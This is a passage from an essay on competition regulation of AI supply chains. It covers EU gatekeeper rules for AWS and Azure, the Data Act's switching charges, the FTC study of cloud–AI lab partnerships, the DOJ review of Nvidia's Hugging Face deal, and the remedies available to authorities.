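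*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the European Commission's reasons: AWS and Azure were the two largest clouds in the EU, many businesses relied on them to reach consumers, and proprietary features made them difficult to leave. The Commission also thought that large investments in AI were strengthening both companies' positions. It said both had held a leading position for nearly two decades, which fits Amazon better than Microsoft, since Azure went on sale only in 2010.

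The Commission and the CMA describe lock-in in much the same way and differ mainly in how they responded to it. The CMA took voluntary steps because it thought they would help customers sooner, while the Commission chose rules it can enforce.

### Rules written for other platforms

Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply with the Digital Markets Act. Kirkwood identifies two duties that apply fairly directly. Article 6(6) bars a gatekeeper from restricting users who want to switch between software and services accessed through its platform, which could help a customer who wants another company's database on AWS. Article 6(9) requires the gatekeeper to give users continuous, real-time access to data they want to take elsewhere.

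Other parts of the Act fit cloud services less well. Its detailed interoperability rules cover operating systems, virtual assistants and messaging. Its duty to offer businesses fair and non-discriminatory access covers app stores, search engines and social networks. So the Act does not clearly forbid the kind of pricing the CMA criticised in Microsoft's software licences. The Act also gives some rights only to end users, and many cloud customers are instead businesses that use the platform to serve their own customers.

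The Commission expected this difficulty and in November 2025 opened a third investigation, into whether the Act could deal effectively with cloud services. That investigation is still open, so Amazon and Microsoft may have to prepare for rules that the Commission later changes.

A gatekeeper that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The limit rises to 20% for repeated breaches, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*. In April 2025 the Commission issued its first fines under the Act, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Each was less than 0.2% of the company's yearly revenue, far below the limit. A company might accept a fine of that size if the practice earned it more than the fine, as some mill tenants did.

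*EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon announced it would challenge its designation in court. A challenge does not normally suspend a company's duties under EU law. Microsoft objected that the Commission had left out Google Cloud. The objection has some merit because Google can keep its interfaces proprietary while its two larger rivals may have to open theirs, but Google has far fewer customers to lock in.

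Another European law, the Data Act, covers cloud providers of every size. It limits switching charges to the provider's own costs until 11 January 2027 and abolishes them after that. A provider can require no more than two months' notice and normally has 30 days to complete the move. If a customer keeps using two clouds, the provider can still charge for the cost of transferring data between them.

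The Data Act had some influence in Britain, since Amazon and Microsoft extended similar terms to British customers. IBM told the CMA that it would charge EU customers only its costs when they switched, but its British customers would not get that rate.

### America's study of AI partnerships

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs. It did this under its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025.

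The study examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies invested more than $20 billion and received shares of the labs' profits or revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to limit what the labs did. The labs promised to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. In some cases the investors also received confidential technical and business information.

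The lab's promise to spend makes such an investment cheaper than it looks. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, and the lab spends $3 billion of it on that company's computing. If the computing costs $2 billion to supply, the cloud company gets $4 billion of shares for a net $3 billion. It also reports $3 billion of sales funded by its own investment.

The FTC's staff worried that these arrangements could make it harder for labs to switch cloud providers and for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, but did not conclude that this had happened. Two of the five commissioners dissented from part of the report, and the study led to no order against the companies. Microsoft replied that its partnership had helped build one of the world's most successful AI start-ups.

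The labs have since become less dependent on single investors. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing in October 2025, although OpenAI agreed at the same time to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Anthropic now buys from four large suppliers. The study is therefore better evidence of how cloud companies used their position in the early years, when a lab had few other places to get both money and accelerators.

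### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports that the site holds more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and that more than 18 million developers use it. The price is $12.93 billion, including up to $1 billion to keep Hugging Face's staff. Nvidia earned that much operating profit about every fifteen days in its latest quarter.

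The US Justice Department is looking into whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report quoted in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Officials are also asking whether Nvidia could use the site against its rivals.

Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open, and EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) reports that it would continue working with other cloud and chip companies. Nvidia presents the site as an open alternative to closed systems such as OpenAI's, and it benefits when people run open models.

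Hugging Face's file storage alone would give Nvidia little control over developers, who could copy open models to another website. Many would if Nvidia began charging for the models or removed them. But Hugging Face also maintains software that developers use to load and train models. If that software worked first and best on Nvidia's chips, a company that wanted to use AMD's might have to wait or do extra work. An outsider would find it hard to prove that such a delay was deliberate, since Nvidia's chips already have the most users and engineers might reasonably start with them.

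The questions are part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials are asking whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. When accelerators are scarce, a larger allocation can be worth more than a discount, so a cloud company might buy networking equipment it did not prefer in order to get the accelerators it needed.

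The department has also examined a $20 billion deal in which Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its senior executives. Officials want to know whether Nvidia chose not to buy the company in order to avoid a merger review. They have also looked at Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai and SchedMD, whose software helps distribute work among many chips. France is conducting its own investigation.

The investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing and may end without a lawsuit. By late October the Justice Department had not publicly made a "second request", the demand for documents that begins an in-depth merger review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

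### What the remedies would change

The European duties and the British commitments mostly aim at interoperability, the ability of different companies' products to work together, which lowers the cost of switching. In the earlier example, switching costs made up only 50 cents of the $3.50 that an API seller could charge, so the seller could still charge $3 with perfect interoperability. Interoperability could reduce what sellers can charge by much more in cloud services, where the software is harder to move.

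A non-discrimination rule requires the owner of an input to offer rivals the same terms as its own business. Such a rule would directly address Microsoft's software prices, but Microsoft might comply by raising the £50 price to £70, so that everyone pays the same. The rule would not have helped at Bovey Tracey, where the customary toll was already the same for every household. An authority also has to check quality, which for an API would require repeated measurements like those Besanson proposes.

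Separation goes further and forbids the owner of a chokepoint from owning businesses that depend on it. A cloud company without a model of its own would have no reason to give rival labs worse service. But separation doesn't limit the price the owner charges for the chokepoint, and it can add a second markup. In the earlier example of two monopolists, keeping them apart raised the price of an hour's computing from $60 to $80. Blocking Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would be a much easier form of separation because the companies have not yet merged.

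A government can also provide computing itself. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 accelerators. It gives researchers an alternative to renting from a cloud company, but all its accelerators came from Nvidia. In late 2025, Amazon was running nearly a hundred times as many chips for Anthropic alone, so public computing on Isambard-AI's scale can support universities but will hardly affect the market price.

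*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare some of these policies. In it, a provider sells firms access to its AI model, and the firms adapt it with their own data and compete for consumers. Policies that increase price competition between the firms help consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive, while subsidies for computing help only when these costs are low. Policies that make the firms compete on quality help consumers in every case, but they raise the provider's profit and reduce the firms' profits.

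The model therefore implies that governments should change policies as computing becomes cheaper. It is hard to know which policy suits 2026, because renting an accelerator has become more expensive while each one produces more. Subsidies also call for care during a shortage, because if factories cannot make more accelerators this year, subsidizing one group of buyers will mostly raise the price for all buyers, and much of the public money will go to the sellers.

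### Beyond one authority's reach

Most of the orders and commitments so far concern cloud services, which are much less concentrated than the layers that supply them. Those layers are also spread across several countries, including the United States, Taiwan and China. An authority can regulate what a foreign company sells in its territory and can sometimes block a merger abroad, but it cannot order a foreign factory to expand.

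The European Commission has jurisdiction over ASML because ASML is Dutch. But competition law generally allows a company to hold a monopoly but not to abuse it, and ASML got its position by building a machine that nobody else could make. A second supplier would have to master the technology, which may take many years whatever an authority decides.

China and the United States are both likely to weigh national interests as well as consumer prices when dealing with Nvidia, the leading chip designer. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law in connection with an earlier acquisition, while the two countries were negotiating over trade. The American Justice Department, asked about Hugging Face, said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence".

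Smaller countries have less bargaining power. The British government has accepted that Britain cannot "own the AI stack", and the CMA leaves questions of technological independence to ministers. An English court could enforce its decree on a mill because the mill could not move, but if Britain ordered Nvidia to lower its prices during a shortage, Nvidia could sell its accelerators elsewhere.
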